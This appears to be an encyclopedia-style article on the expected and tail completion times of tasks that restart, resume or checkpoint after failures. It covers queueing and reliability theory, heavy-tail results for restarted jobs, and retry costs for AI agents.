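# Total completion time when a failed task restarts from scratch or resumes from a checkpoint

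## Tasks, failures and ways to recover

A task that can fail before it finishes, such as a computer program or a file transfer, takes longer on average than it would on equipment that never failed. The delay depends on how often failures occur and how much work each one destroys. Some systems resume an interrupted task exactly where it stopped, some restart it from scratch, and others save their state from time to time and resume from the last saved copy. Mathematicians and engineers have studied these delays since the early 1960s, first for waiting lines and later for computers. The delays also matter for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks step by step, because one mistake partway through can spoil the whole run.

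Suppose a job needs eight hours of work, and the system has a 50% chance of getting through any two hours without a failure. If failures destroy no work, the job takes eight hours of work however many failures there are. If every failure sends the job back to the beginning, it takes about 43 hours on average, because the expected time then grows exponentially with the length of the job.

### Ideal time, failure time and total completion time

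The *ideal time* of a task is how long it takes if nothing fails. It is written t when it is fixed and known, and T when it varies at random from task to task. In the example, t is eight hours. The *failure time* U is how long an attempt would run before its first failure if the task did not finish first, so an attempt succeeds exactly when U exceeds the ideal time. The *total completion time* X is all the working time up to the end of the task, including failed attempts. Other names for ideal time and total completion time are common. *Asymptotic efficiency of restart and checkpointing* (Sodre, 2018) calls them "ideal" and "actual" time, and *Optimal Checkpointing of Real-Time Tasks* (Shin, Lin and Lee, 1987) calls them "computation time" and "execution time".

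The *survival function* S(u) = P(U > u) gives the probability that an attempt runs for at least a time u without failing. The *failure rate*, or hazard rate, is the chance of failing per unit of time, given no failure so far. Suppose this rate has the same value β at every moment. In a very short interval du, a fraction β du of the surviving attempts then fails, and the survival function that shrinks in this way is

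S(u) = e^(−βu).

Failures of this kind form a Poisson process, so the number of failures in w hours of work follows a Poisson distribution with mean βw, and the numbers of failures in separate stretches of time are independent.

The *half-life* is the task length at which one attempt succeeds half the time. Setting S(u) to one half gives a half-life of (ln 2)/β, so a half-life of two hours means a failure rate β of about 0.35 per hour. The average failure time is 1/β, or about 2.9 hours, which is longer than the half-life because a few attempts run for a very long time and raise the average. The eight-hour job is four half-lives long, so a single attempt completes it with probability (1/2)⁴, or one in sixteen.

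A constant failure rate is *memoryless*. If an attempt has already survived s hours, the probability that it survives another u hours is S(s + u)/S(s) = S(u), the same as for a new attempt. An attempt six hours into the eight-hour job has an even chance of surviving the next two hours, and so does a new one. The older attempt is more likely to finish the job, with probability 1/2 instead of 1/16, but only because it has less work left.

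### Resume, restart and replace

Asmussen, Fiorini and colleagues (2008), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over*, sort practical recovery schemes into three classes. Under *resume*, the job continues exactly where it stopped. Under *restart*, the same job begins again from zero. Their examples of restart are a program that saves no intermediate results, a file copy that discards the partial file after a transmission error, and a dropped customer service call, after which the caller must explain everything again to a different agent. Under *replace*, the system abandons the failed job and starts another, whose length is a new random draw from the same distribution.

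Older papers use longer names: preemptive resume, preemptive repeat identical (restart) and preemptive repeat different (replace). The terms come from queueing theory, where an urgent customer may interrupt, or preempt, the one being served. *Preemptive Priority Queues*, a paper from the 1960s, treats the three as alternative service policies in this setting. The terms carried over because a machine failure interrupts a job in the same way.

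One timeline of failures is enough to show how the rules differ. Suppose the system fails after 3 hours of work, again after another 5.5 hours, and a third time after 1 more hour, then runs for 9.5 hours without failing. Counting only working time, the failures occur at hours 3, 8.5 and 9.5.

With resume, the job has three hours behind it at the first failure and needs five more, so it ends at hour 8, before the second failure. With restart, all three attempts come to nothing and the fourth runs the full eight hours. In general, if N attempts fail before one succeeds,

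X = U₁ + U₂ + … + U_N + T,

and here the sum is 3 + 5.5 + 1 + 8, or 17.5 hours. The timeline is a kind one, since only one failure-free run in sixteen lasts eight hours.

With replace, the outcome depends on which job comes next. If the next job needs four hours, the system finishes it at hour 7, sooner than the original eight-hour job could have ended even without a failure, but the original job is still undone. Failures are more likely to interrupt long jobs than short ones, so replacement tends to discard long jobs, while restart keeps each one until it is finished. Kulkarni, Nicola and Trivedi point out in *On Modeling the Performance and Reliability of Multi-Mode Computer Systems* that the difference disappears only when all jobs have the same length.

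Checkpointing falls between restart and resume. A *checkpoint* is a saved state from which work can continue after a failure. Checkpoints divide the job into K *segments*, each of length h when the spacing is even. A failure destroys only the work since the last checkpoint, so the job follows the restart rule within each segment, and a job with one segment is a restart job. As the segments get shorter, the loss per failure shrinks towards zero, and if saving takes no time, the job behaves more and more as it would under resume. This may be why Asmussen and colleagues count a checkpoint "shortly before the failure point" as a form of resume. *Time inhomogeneity in longest gap and longest run problems* (2015) instead lists checkpointing as a fourth rule. Treating it separately seems better here, because a failure several hours after the last checkpoint destroys hours of work, while under resume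 it would destroy none.

Suppose the eight-hour job saves its state every two hours and saving takes no time. The failure at hour 3 erases one hour of work, the failure at hour 8.5 erases an hour and a half, and the failure at hour 9.5 erases another hour. Adding these 3.5 lost hours to the ideal time gives a total of 11.5 hours.

| Rule | After the failure at hour 3 | After the failure at hour 8.5 | After the failure at hour 9.5 | Total completion time |
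|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resume | continues with 3 hours done | already finished | already finished | 8 hours |
| Checkpoint every 2 hours | continues with 2 hours done | continues with 6 hours done | continues with 6 hours done | 11.5 hours |
| Restart | begins again | begins again | begins again | 17.5 hours |
| Replace | begins a new four-hour job | already finished | already finished | 7 hours, for a different job |

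### Early models, and the trouble with restart

*Completion times of jobs on two-state service processes and their asymptotic behavior* (Baykal-Gürsoy, Figueroa-Candia and Duan, 2025) traces all three rules to a 1962 paper by Donald Gaver on waiting lines with interrupted service. Gaver assumed that interruptions arrive as a Poisson process and derived the completion time under each rule. He also noticed that the average completion time under restart may be infinite when job lengths are random.

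Computer engineers came to the problem about two decades later. In 1980 Castillo and Siewiorek presented a model with two kinds of failure, one that destroyed the work and one that did not. The first kind could occur while the system was still under repair from the second. Duda (1983), in *The effects of checkpointing on program execution time*, derived the expected running time of a program of fixed length under Poisson failures. The most general treatment of the period is by Kulkarni, Nicola and Trivedi (1987), in *The completion time of a job on multimode systems*. In their model, the computer moves at random among states, possibly infinitely many, each with its own working speed. When the state changes, the job may resume, or it may have to start over with the same length or a new one.

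Resume and replace soon became routine problems, but restart did not, because of what the system has to remember. The standard tool for such problems is a finite Markov chain, a process that moves among a fixed list of states and whose future depends only on its current state. The time it takes to reach a final state has a *phase-type* distribution, as do many realistic job lengths, at least approximately. Bobbio and Trivedi, in *Computation of the distribution of the completion time*, proved that a phase-type job length leads to a phase-type completion time under resume and repeat policies, a result that Asmussen and colleagues cite for resume and replace. Under resume, the chain only has to keep its place when a failure occurs, while under replace it goes back to the start with a newly drawn job length.

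Restart requires tracking more information, because a failed job must run again with the same length T. Each failure gives a lower bound on T. If an attempt fails after 3 hours, the job needs more than 3 hours, and a later failure after 5.5 hours raises that bound to 5.5. The outcome of the next attempt depends on T itself, which can be any positive number, so no finite list of states can store it.

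The same obstacle shows up in the algebra. The Laplace transform of X, written E[e^(−sX)], packs the whole distribution of X into a function of s, and for a phase-type distribution it is always one polynomial divided by another. Let L(s) = E[e^(−sT)] be the transform of the ideal time. Each attempt either finishes the job or fails and leaves the system where it began. With one working speed and instant repair, the equations that Kulkarni and colleagues build on this fact reduce to

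replace: E[e^(−sX)] = (s + β) L(s + β) / (s + β L(s + β))

restart: E[e^(−sX)] = E[ (s + β) e^(−(s+β)T) / (s + β e^(−(s+β)T)) ]

For replace, every attempt has a new length, so we average the numerator and the denominator over job lengths separately. If L is a ratio of polynomials, so is the result. For restart, a job keeps the same length across attempts, so we must average the whole fraction as the last step, and the result is no longer a ratio of polynomials.

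Chimento and Trivedi (1993), in *The Completion Time of Programs on Processors Subject to Failure and Repair*, computed completion-time distributions numerically by inverting the transform. According to Asmussen and colleagues, this gave restart results only up to about three times the average ideal time, and the method seems to become unstable beyond that. It therefore could not describe the long delays, which are of most interest. In the lecture slides *Markov Renewal Methods in Restart Problems in Complex Systems*, Asmussen (2015) marks the mean of X as "easy" and the probability that X exceeds a given value as the "main problem". The eventual answer was that restart delays often have power-law tails, which no finite Markov chain can reproduce.

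### Whether one attempt succeeds, and how long success takes

The probability that a single attempt finishes the task, S(t), is easy to confuse with the distribution of X, the total working time until the task is done when failures are followed by recovery. The recovery rule has no effect on S(t), but it can change X enormously. The eight-hour job has a one-in-sixteen chance of finishing in a single attempt under either rule, yet it takes exactly eight working hours under resume and about 43 on average under restart.

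*A Unified Model for Performance and Reliability of Fault-Tolerant/Multi-Mode Systems* (Kulkarni, Nicola and Trivedi, 1984) separates the probability that a job completes before the system fails from the distribution of its completion time when the system can recover. The model also connects the two. If every failure is fatal, the completion time X equals t with probability S(t) and is infinite otherwise. The eight-hour job therefore takes eight hours with probability 1/16 and otherwise never finishes. If the system can recover and there is no time limit, this fixed-length job is certain to finish even under restart, because the probability that n attempts all fail is (15/16)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

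An AI agent's measured success rate on one try is an estimate of S(t). Working out the completion time X also requires knowing what the agent, or whoever runs it, does after a failure. If there is a deadline, the probability of finishing within a budget B of working time is P(X ≤ B), which depends on the whole distribution of X, not just its average.

### Assumptions of the basic model

Besides a constant failure rate, the basic model makes four assumptions that are convenient but may not hold. One is that failures are detected as soon as they occur. Shin and colleagues describe this as the common assumption in earlier work on checkpointing, but object that no detection mechanism can claim to catch every failure. Some failures are detected only after a delay, and others are never detected, in which case the task may finish with an unreliable result.

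Resuming from a checkpoint also assumes that the saved state is sound. This is closely tied to prompt detection, because a checkpoint made after a failure but before it is detected may preserve the error. Shin and colleagues observe that if the system keeps only that checkpoint, the task has to start again from the beginning. They therefore run a test before every save, and they also allow for failure of the storage device. Either problem can force a system designed for checkpointing to restart the task from scratch.

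Attempts are independent of one another, and their failure times have the same distribution and do not depend on the ideal time. These assumptions fit power cuts well enough. But Asmussen also lists "problems with the task itself" among the causes of failure, and a program with a bug that takes effect in its fifth hour may well stop there on every attempt, in which case restarting it will never help. The assumptions may also fail when conditions change. *Time inhomogeneity in longest gap and longest run problems* gives the example of a system load that varies over time and alters the failure rate, the working speed or both.

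Finally, repair takes no time. Asmussen and colleagues leave it out, saying it can be handled separately. The correction is simple if one knows how many failures occur before the job is done, but its size differs between the rules. If each repair in the timeline above took half an hour, the eight-hour job would end half an hour later under resume, where there is one failure, and an hour and a half later under restart, where there are three.

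## Expected time when every failure means starting over

The 43-hour average for the eight-hour job follows from a short argument about the first attempt. Either the attempt lasts the full ideal time t and finishes the task, or it fails earlier and the system faces the same task with nothing done. In symbols,

X = min(U, t) + 1{U ≤ t} · X′,

where 1{U ≤ t} equals 1 if the attempt fails and 0 if it succeeds, and X′ is the working time needed after the failure. Because attempts are independent and alike, X′ has the same distribution as X and does not depend on how the first attempt went. Taking averages gives

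E[X] = E[min(U, t)] + P(U ≤ t) · E[X],

and solving for E[X] gives

E[X] = E[min(U, t)] / P(U > t).

The last step requires E[X] to be finite. This is true if P(U > t) is positive, because no attempt lasts longer than t and the average number of attempts is 1/P(U > t).

The numerator is the average length of an attempt, failed or successful, and the formula multiplies it by the expected number of attempts. The formula does not require a constant failure rate. If U were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 hours, an attempt at the eight-hour job would last 4.8 hours on average and succeed one time in five, so the job would take 24 hours on average.

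Pal and Reuveni (2016), in *First Passage Under Restart*, apply the same argument to a wider class of problems, such as a search whose duration is random. Restarting can shorten the average search because it cuts off searches that would otherwise run long, but it can't shorten the average for a task of fixed length. Their process draws a new duration after every restart, as under the replace rule, but this makes no difference when the length is fixed.

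### A constant failure rate

With a constant failure rate β, the average attempt lasts (1 − e^(−βt))/β and succeeds with probability e^(−βt). Dividing one by the other gives

E[X] = (e^(βt) − 1)/β.

The expected number of attempts is e^(βt), or 16 for the eight-hour job. Only the last attempt succeeds, so the expected number of failures is e^(βt) − 1, or 15. The other factor, 1/β, is the average working time per failure, about 2.89 hours. Multiplying the two gives an expected total working time of 43.3 hours.

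The 43.3-hour total includes the eight hours of the successful attempt. Failed attempts are shorter than 1/β on average, because they must end before hour eight. In *Checkpointing strategies for parallel jobs*, Bougeret, Casanova and colleagues give the mean length of a failed attempt as 1/β − t/(e^(βt) − 1), which is 2.35 hours here. Fifteen failed attempts take 35.3 hours, and the final eight hours bring the total to 43.3. Sodre also divides the mean into the ideal time plus the time lost, in a formula that holds for other failure distributions too.

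For a half-life of two hours, the numbers are as follows.

| Ideal time (hours) | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Expected failures | Expected total completion time (hours) | Ratio to ideal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 0.41 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 25% | 3 | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 6.3% | 15 | 43 | 5.4 |
| 16 | 0.39% | 255 | 736 | 46 |
| 32 | 0.0015% | 65,535 | 189,000 | 5,900 |

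The last task would take more than 21 years of continuous work. For tasks shorter than the half-life, restarting adds little time. When βt is small, the mean is close to t(1 + βt/2), because a failure has a probability of about βt and wastes about half the task's length in work. Doubling a task's length from t to 2t multiplies its expected time by exactly 1 + e^(βt). That factor is 2.4 for the one-hour task, 17 for the eight-hour task and 257 for the sixteen-hour task.

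The relative delay depends only on the ratio of task length to half-life. A task that is m half-lives long takes (2^m − 1)/ln 2 half-lives to finish on average, so a change in reliability affects long tasks much more than short ones. Doubling the half-life to four hours cuts the expected time for the eight-hour job from 43 hours to about 17, and for the 32-hour job from 189,000 hours to about 1,470.

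These figures count working time only. For a job with no checkpoints, the formula of Bougeret and colleagues adds repairs as follows:

expected elapsed time = e^(βR) · (1/β + D) · (e^(βt) − 1),

where D is the time the machine is down after a failure and R is the time it needs to reload the job. A further failure can occur during the reload but not during the downtime. Half an hour of downtime per failure raises the eight-hour job from 43.3 to 50.8 hours. Half an hour of reloading instead raises it to 51.5, because some reloads fail as well.

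### Tasks made of steps

Many tasks consist of separate steps, such as the commands an AI agent issues one after another. Suppose the task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability q independently of the others, and a failed step sends the task back to step one. An attempt always includes its first step, includes a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. Its average length is therefore

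1 + q + q² + … + q^(n−1) = (1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q)

steps, and it succeeds with probability qⁿ. *The Pólya and Sisyphus lattice random walks with resetting* (2021) gives the discrete counterpart of the general formula, again the average attempt divided by the chance of success, and here it yields

expected steps = (q^(−n) − 1)/(1 − q).

A restarted task of n steps ends at the first run of n successes in a row. *Recurrence algorithms of waiting time for the success run of length k* (Oh, Park and Kim, 2022) traces work on that waiting time back to the era of Abraham de Moivre, the eighteenth-century mathematician. Differentiating the paper's generating function for the waiting time once gives the same mean. If the eight-hour job consists of four two-hour steps, each step has a 50% chance of success, and the job takes 30 step attempts on average, or 60 hours. The chance that the job ends at exactly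 the v-th attempt is f/2^v, where f is 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, 15, … for v = 4, 5, 6, …, and each term after the first four is the sum of the four before it.

The mean is 60 hours here, compared with 43 in the continuous model, because a failed step still takes its full time. An error ten minutes into a two-hour step uses up the whole two hours, whereas in the continuous model work stops at the moment of failure. Shorter steps reduce the difference, with a mean of 47.1 hours for half-hour steps and 43.4 for one-minute steps.

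### Late detection

The length of a step can also be read as the time between tests. Suppose an error spoils the work but nobody notices until the next test, and the whole task then starts again. The number of attempts does not change, since late detection has no effect on whether an attempt succeeds. Each failed attempt simply runs longer. For the eight-hour job, with tests that take no time, the means are:

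| When a failure comes to light | Expected total completion time (hours) |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 43 |
| At a test every half hour | 47 |
| At a test every two hours | 60 |
| At a test every four hours | 80 |
| Only at the end of the attempt | 128 |

In the last case every attempt lasts the full ideal time, so

E[X] = t · e^(βt),

which is 16 attempts of eight hours each. Late detection multiplies the prompt-detection mean by βt/(1 − e^(−βt)), about 3 for the eight-hour job and 11 for the 32-hour job. This penalty grows only in proportion to length when tasks are long, so it is much smaller than the exponential cost of restarting. Tests that only reveal errors, without saving any work, can recover this factor and no more. If the final test itself takes time c, the mean becomes (t + c)e^(βt).

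In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a formula of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model had to carry out sixteen arithmetic operations in a row, each time multiplying a number by one constant, adding another and keeping the last sixteen digits. In calibration runs it made an error in about 4.9% of steps. When a program checked only the final result and sent every wrong chain back to the start, the formula (1 − 0.049)^(−16) predicted 2.23 attempts per chain, or about 36 steps. The measured average was 2.08 attempts, or about 33 steps, which is about 7% lower. If the program had caught each error at once, the step formula would have given about 25 steps.

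The agreement is good for a forecast fixed in advance, but it covers only one model on an artificial task. Zhao and colleagues also found that error rates varied sharply along the chain, so a single error rate describes the individual steps poorly. The average number of attempts seems less sensitive to this variation than one might expect.

Economic measures of language models often take the late-detection form, because a model typically produces a whole answer before anyone checks it. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines the cost of a correct solution as the expected cost of one attempt divided by the probability that the attempt is correct, so the cost is infinite for a problem the model can never solve.

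That definition applies only to one task at a time. Suppose half of a set of tasks succeed with probability 0.9 per attempt and the other half with probability 0.1. The average number of attempts per task is about 5.6, because the easy tasks need 1.1 on average and the hard ones need ten. Calculating it from the average success rate of 0.5 would give only two. Huang (2026) uses this mixture in *The Retry Tax* to show how capping the number of attempts affects the average number of attempts per completed task. If all tasks were equally hard, that average would be the same at every cap. If they differ, it rises with the cap, because the tasks left after each round are increasingly the hard ones.

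Huang also measured the effect in recorded runs of OpenHands, a software agent that writes code, on 500 programming tasks. The agent completed 59.7% of the tasks with one attempt at each and 70.0% with up to four, while the cost per completed task rose from about $0.70 to $1.32. If every task had a 59.7% chance of success on each attempt, the agent would have completed 97% within four attempts. So a success rate averaged over many tasks is a poor value to use in the restart formula, even if attempts at any one task are independent.

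### The spread of delays for a fixed length

For a task of fixed length, the number of failures N before the first success has a geometric distribution. The probability of at least n failures is P(U ≤ t)ⁿ. The eight-hour job fails 15 times on average, but has a 4% chance of failing 50 or more times.

The tail of X follows from the argument that gave the mean. Let G be the distribution of the failure time U, so that G(dy) is the probability of a failure in a very short interval at y. If the job is still unfinished at some time x ≥ t, the first attempt must have failed at some moment y, and the rest of the job must take longer than x − y. Therefore

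P(X > x) = ∫₀ᵗ P(X > x − y) G(dy).

Now try a solution of the form P(X > x) = C·e^(−γx). The constant C and the factor e^(−γx) cancel, leaving a condition on γ alone:

∫₀ᵗ e^(γy) G(dy) = 1.

At γ = 0 the left side is P(U ≤ t), which is less than 1 because an attempt may succeed. The left side increases steadily with γ, so exactly one positive rate γ(t) satisfies the equation. Asmussen and colleagues prove that the tail does settle into this exponential form, using a theory that actuaries developed to estimate the chance of an insurer's ruin. An inequality from the same theory gives bounds at every x ≥ t:

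e^(−γx) ≤ P(X > x) ≤ e^(γt) · e^(−γx).

With a constant failure rate, the condition reduces to γ = β·e^(−(β−γ)t), which is easy to solve by repeated substitution. For the eight-hour job, γ is about 0.0269 per hour, so the chance that the job is still unfinished eventually halves every 26 hours. The job has an 8% chance of taking more than 100 hours, a 0.5% chance of taking more than 200, and about a one in 40,000 chance of taking more than 400.

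These probabilities fall faster than a power law. Doubling x from 100 to 200 hours divides the probability by about 15, and doubling it from 200 to 400 divides it by about 215. Under a power law, each doubling would eventually divide it by the same factor. The mean grows exponentially with task length, but that is separate from the shape of the distribution at a fixed length. The result also doesn't depend on a constant failure rate. Even if failure times have a power-law tail, no failed attempt at a task of length t can last longer than t, and the number of failures is still geometric.

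For long tasks γ has a simple approximation. Since γ is then small, e^(γy) is close to 1 + γy, and the condition becomes P(U ≤ t) + γE[U] ≈ 1. Hence

γ(t) ≈ P(U > t)/E[U],

provided that the average failure time E[U] is finite. For the eight-hour job this gives 0.0217, about a fifth too low, but for the sixteen-hour job the error is only about 2%. The right side is also close to 1/E[X] for long tasks, which suggests that the whole distribution of X, and not just its tail, is nearly exponential. A theorem of Alfréd Rényi on sums with a geometric number of terms confirms this. *New rates for exponential approximation and the theorems of Rényi and Yaglom* (2009) bounds the error for such sums by a multiple of the success probability, which is one in 16 for an attempt at the eight-hour job and one in 256 at sixteen hours.

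An exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean. From the second-moment formula of Pal and Reuveni, the variance under a constant failure rate works out as

Var(X) = (e^(2βt) − 1 − 2βt·e^(βt))/β².

The eight-hour job has a mean completion time of 43 hours and a standard deviation of 37 hours. For the sixteen-hour job, the mean is 736 hours and the standard deviation is about 722. The mean is therefore a poor forecast for any single run. Half of all runs of the eight-hour job finish within about 32 hours, while one in twelve takes more than 100. After each failure of that job, the expected remaining time is again 43 hours, no matter how many failures came before.

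According to Asmussen's lecture slides, total completion time has an exponential tail when the task length is fixed, but a heavy tail when lengths are random and have no upper limit. This is because the decay rate γ(t) falls towards zero as the task length t grows, so the tail decays more slowly for longer tasks.

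## Why random task lengths produce power-law delays

For a task of known length, the chance that it is still unfinished falls exponentially with time, but random lengths can make it fall as a power law instead. Suppose task lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of two hours, so that P(T > t) = e^(−λt) with λ = 0.5 per hour, and the half-life for running without a failure is again two hours. Every two hours added to t divides the probability that a task is longer than t by about 2.7. Under restart, two more hours also roughly double the expected completion time of a long task. Doubling the delay therefore divides the probability of exceeding it by about 2.7, whether the delay goes from 100 hours to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000, and this constant ratio makes the tail a power law.

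The exponent follows from the same reasoning. A long task takes about e^(βt)/β on average, so a completion time of x or more usually requires an ideal time of at least ln(βx)/β. The probability of such a length is

e^(−λ·ln(βx)/β) = (βx)^(−λ/β).

The exponent is therefore α = λ/β, the mean failure time divided by the mean task length. In the example it is 2.89/2, or about 1.4.

This shortcut ignores the spread of completion times at a given length. For a long task of length t, the completion time is nearly exponential with rate βe^(−βt), and averaging over lengths gives

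P(X > x) ≈ ∫₀^∞ exp(−βx·e^(−βt)) · λe^(−λt) dt.

The substitution y = βx·e^(−βt) turns the right side into α(βx)^(−α) times the integral of y^(α−1)e^(−y) from 0 to βx. As x grows, that integral approaches the gamma function Γ(α), which extends factorials to fractions, and the result is

P(X > x) ≈ Γ(α + 1)/(βx)^α.

The spread changes the constant but not the exponent.

### When the mean is infinite

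Averaging the fixed-length mean (e^(βt) − 1)/β over exponential task lengths gives

E[X] = 1/(λ − β) if λ > β,

and an infinite mean otherwise. The second moment of X grows like e^(2βt), so the variance is finite only if λ > 2β. In terms of the exponent, the mean requires α > 1 and the variance α > 2. With a two-hour half-life, the mean becomes infinite once the average task length reaches 2.9 hours, and the variance already does so at 1.4 hours.

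| Mean task length (hours) | Exponent α | Mean completion time (hours) | Standard deviation (hours) | Chance of more than 100 hours | Chance of more than 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 0.01% | 0.00002% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 6.5 | infinite | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 0.7 | infinite | infinite | 7% | 1.3% |

The probabilities in the table use the exact decay rate for each task length because the power-law formula can be inaccurate at moderate delays. At 100 hours, the formula's result is only about 5% too high for the four-hour tasks but nearly double the true probability for the one-hour tasks.

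If every task took exactly four hours, the mean completion time would be 8.7 hours. Random lengths with the same average make the mean infinite, although every task still finishes eventually. In practice, the measured average never settles, however many tasks are run. Among 100 tasks, one on average takes more than about 1,500 hours. Among 1,000 tasks, one on average takes more than about 37,000 hours, so the larger batch tends to have a longer average completion time.

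Sodre describes the same problem as a loss of efficiency, where efficiency is the time a long sequence of tasks would take without failures divided by the time it actually takes. Whether efficiency stays above zero depends on how the tails of the task lengths and failure times compare. For independent exponential lengths, it is 1 − 1/α when α exceeds 1, and zero otherwise. This gives 65% for the one-hour tasks, 31% for the two-hour tasks and zero for the four-hour tasks.

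Very long delays almost always come from long tasks rather than from bad luck with ordinary ones. *Importance Sampling for Failure Recovery Probabilities in Computing and Data Transmission* (Asmussen, 2008) gives the distribution of the task length given that the completion time exceeds x. The distribution centres near ln(βx)/β, and its spread does not grow with x. When task lengths average two hours, a delay of more than 1,000 hours typically involves a task of about 17 hours, give or take three. A task of exactly two hours has less than one chance in 10³⁰⁰ of taking that long.

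### Task lengths and failure times of other shapes

*Characterizing Heavy-Tailed Distributions Induced by Retransmissions* (Jelenković and Tan, 2013) credits the discovery of these power laws to Fiorini, Sheahan and Lipsky, who published it in 2005. Sheahan, Lipsky, Fiorini and Asmussen proved them rigorously in 2006 by showing that if task lengths have an exponential tail with rate λ, every moment of X of order λ/β or higher is infinite. Asmussen and colleagues, who extended the theory to almost any pair of distributions, report that the numerical illustrations in the 2006 paper fitted the predicted tails very well.

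The exponential case is special in one way that is easy to miss. The λ in the exponent is the rate at which the tail of the length distribution falls, which in general is not one over the mean. Consider tasks made of two stages, each with an exponential length averaging one hour, under the restart rule for the task as a whole. Their mean length is two hours, but their tail falls at a rate of 1 per hour, so α is 2.9 and not 1.4. The mean completion time is 3.9 hours, compared with 6.5 for exponential lengths with the same mean. Asmussen gives the general formula for this family. If the density of task lengths behaves like c·t^(a−1)·e^(−λt) for large t, then

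P(X > x) ≈ c·Γ(α)/β^(a+α) · (ln x)^(a−1)/x^α,

with α = λ/β as before. The two-stage tasks have a = 2, which adds a factor of ln x but leaves the power unchanged. An average task length is therefore not enough to predict the exponent.

Asmussen and colleagues also proved that X has a heavy tail whenever task lengths have no upper limit. A tail is heavy if, for every ε > 0, P(X > x) exceeds e^(−εx) once x is large enough. The proof uses the decay rate γ(t) from the fixed-length case, which falls towards zero as tasks get longer, so for any ε there is a length t₀ with γ(t₀) < ε. A positive share of tasks are longer than t₀, and their completion times alone have a tail that falls more slowly than e^(−εx), so the tail of X does too.

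A heavy tail need not be a power law, and its shape depends on how the tails of T and U compare. Heavier-tailed task lengths make delays worse, as one would expect. Heavier-tailed failure times make them better, because more attempts then last long enough to finish a long task. If the two distributions are identical and the mean failure time is finite, the result is always

P(X > x) ≈ E[U]/x,

no matter what the common distribution is.

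This can be proved by ranking. A task fails at least n times exactly when its length T exceeds each of the first n failure times U₁, …, U_n. If all n + 1 numbers are independent draws from one distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest, so

P(N ≥ n) = 1/(n + 1).

One task in 100 therefore fails at least 99 times. Only a long task fails many times, and its failed attempts average close to E[U] each, so X is about N·E[U] and its tail is about E[U]/x. The tail exponent is 1, and X has an infinite mean. Asmussen and colleagues call the result "more of a curiosity", since nothing about restarting tasks would make the distributions of T and U identical. But it shows that delays can have an infinite mean even when T and U both have very light tails.

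Their main theorem covers the cases where each tail is a power law or an exponential of a power of t. In the table, a, b, p and q are positive constants, and the mean failure time is finite.

| P(T > t) falls like | P(U > t) falls like | P(X > x) falls like | Weight of the resulting tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−a·t^p) | e^(−b·t^q) | exp(−c·(ln x)^(p/q)), with c = a/b^(p/q) | power law if p = q, lighter if p > q, heavier if p < q |
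| 1/t^a | 1/t^b | 1/x^(a/b) | power law |
| 1/t^a | e^(−b·t^q) | 1/(ln x)^(a/q) | heavier than any power law |
| e^(−a·t^p) | 1/t^b | exp(−x^(p/(b+p))) | lighter than any power law, heavier than exponential |

In the first three rows, "falls like" means that the ratio of the two sides' logarithms approaches 1, which determines the exponent but not the constant in front. In the last row, it means a looser relation that determines only the power of x inside the exponential.

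A constant failure rate corresponds to q = 1, so power-law task lengths give the third row. Suppose every task takes at least one hour without failures and P(T > t) = 1/t², which again gives a mean length of two hours. With a two-hour half-life, about 0.3% of tasks take more than 1,000 hours to finish. The share that take more than a million hours is about 0.07%, less than a fivefold drop.

Task lengths with a Gaussian tail, where p = 2, are at the other extreme. With a constant failure rate, the tail of X then falls like exp(−c·(ln x)²), as it does for a lognormal distribution, and all the moments of X are finite. Restarting tasks of random length therefore produces power-law delays only when long tasks and long failure-free runs become rare in a similar way.

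### Counting retransmissions

Jelenković and Tan reached these results by studying communication networks, where many protocols follow the restart rule and a file's ideal time is its transmission time. They first counted the failed transmissions and then converted the count into time, whereas Asmussen and colleagues worked on the total time directly.

Let Z = P(U > T | T) be the probability that one attempt succeeds at a task whose length is T. It varies from task to task, and given its value, n attempts all fail with probability (1 − Z)ⁿ. Averaging over tasks gives

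P(N ≥ n) = E[(1 − Z)ⁿ] ≈ E[e^(−nZ)],

where the approximation holds because only tasks with a small Z matter when n is large. The same average describes repeated sampling from a language model on problems of unequal difficulty.

The next step is to find how Z is distributed. Write F̄(t) = P(T > t), and suppose that F̄(t) = P(U > t)^α for some α. Exponential distributions satisfy this with α = λ/β. If we insert the random length T into its own survival function, the result V = F̄(T) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because by definition a fraction v of tasks are so long that F̄(T) is below v. Since Z = V^(1/α), the probability that Z is below z is z^α. Its density is αz^(α−1), and therefore

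E[e^(−nZ)] ≈ α ∫₀^∞ z^(α−1) e^(−nz) dz = Γ(α + 1)/n^α.

This calculation does not require a constant failure rate. The number of failures has a power-law tail because the share of tasks with a success probability below z shrinks only as a power of z. According to *Retransmission Delays With Bounded Packets* (Tan, Swapna and Shroff, 2014), engineers had missed this because they assumed that the number of retransmissions was geometric, which would rule out such long delays. The geometric distribution is correct for packets of one size, but not for a mixture of sizes.

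To convert the count into time, note that n failures take about n times the average length of one cycle, which consists of a failure time and the repair after it. Writing D for the repair time, the tail of the total elapsed time is

P(elapsed time > x) ≈ Γ(α + 1) · (E[U] + E[D])^α / x^α.

Repairs change the constant but not α, provided that very long repairs are rare enough. For the two-hour tasks above, half an hour of repair after each failure makes any given very long delay about 26% more likely.

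The best-known consequence concerns files whose lengths have a Gaussian tail, which falls much faster than an exponential one. Jelenković and Tan considered the case where transmission times and failure times are both absolute values of normal variables with mean zero, with standard deviations σ_T and σ_U. Up to a logarithmic factor, the number of retransmissions then has a power-law tail with exponent

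α = σ_U²/σ_T².

If σ_T is half of σ_U, α is 4 and very long delays are fairly rare. If σ_T is larger than σ_U, α is below 1 and the mean delay is infinite, even though files many times longer than average almost never occur.

The result depends on the failure times being Gaussian as well. A connection of this kind becomes more likely to fail the longer it has been running, so long failure-free runs are as rare as long files. With a constant failure rate, Gaussian lengths do not produce a power law. In both cases, the outcome depends on how the tails of the length and failure-time distributions match, which Jelenković and Tan present as their main discovery for engineering.

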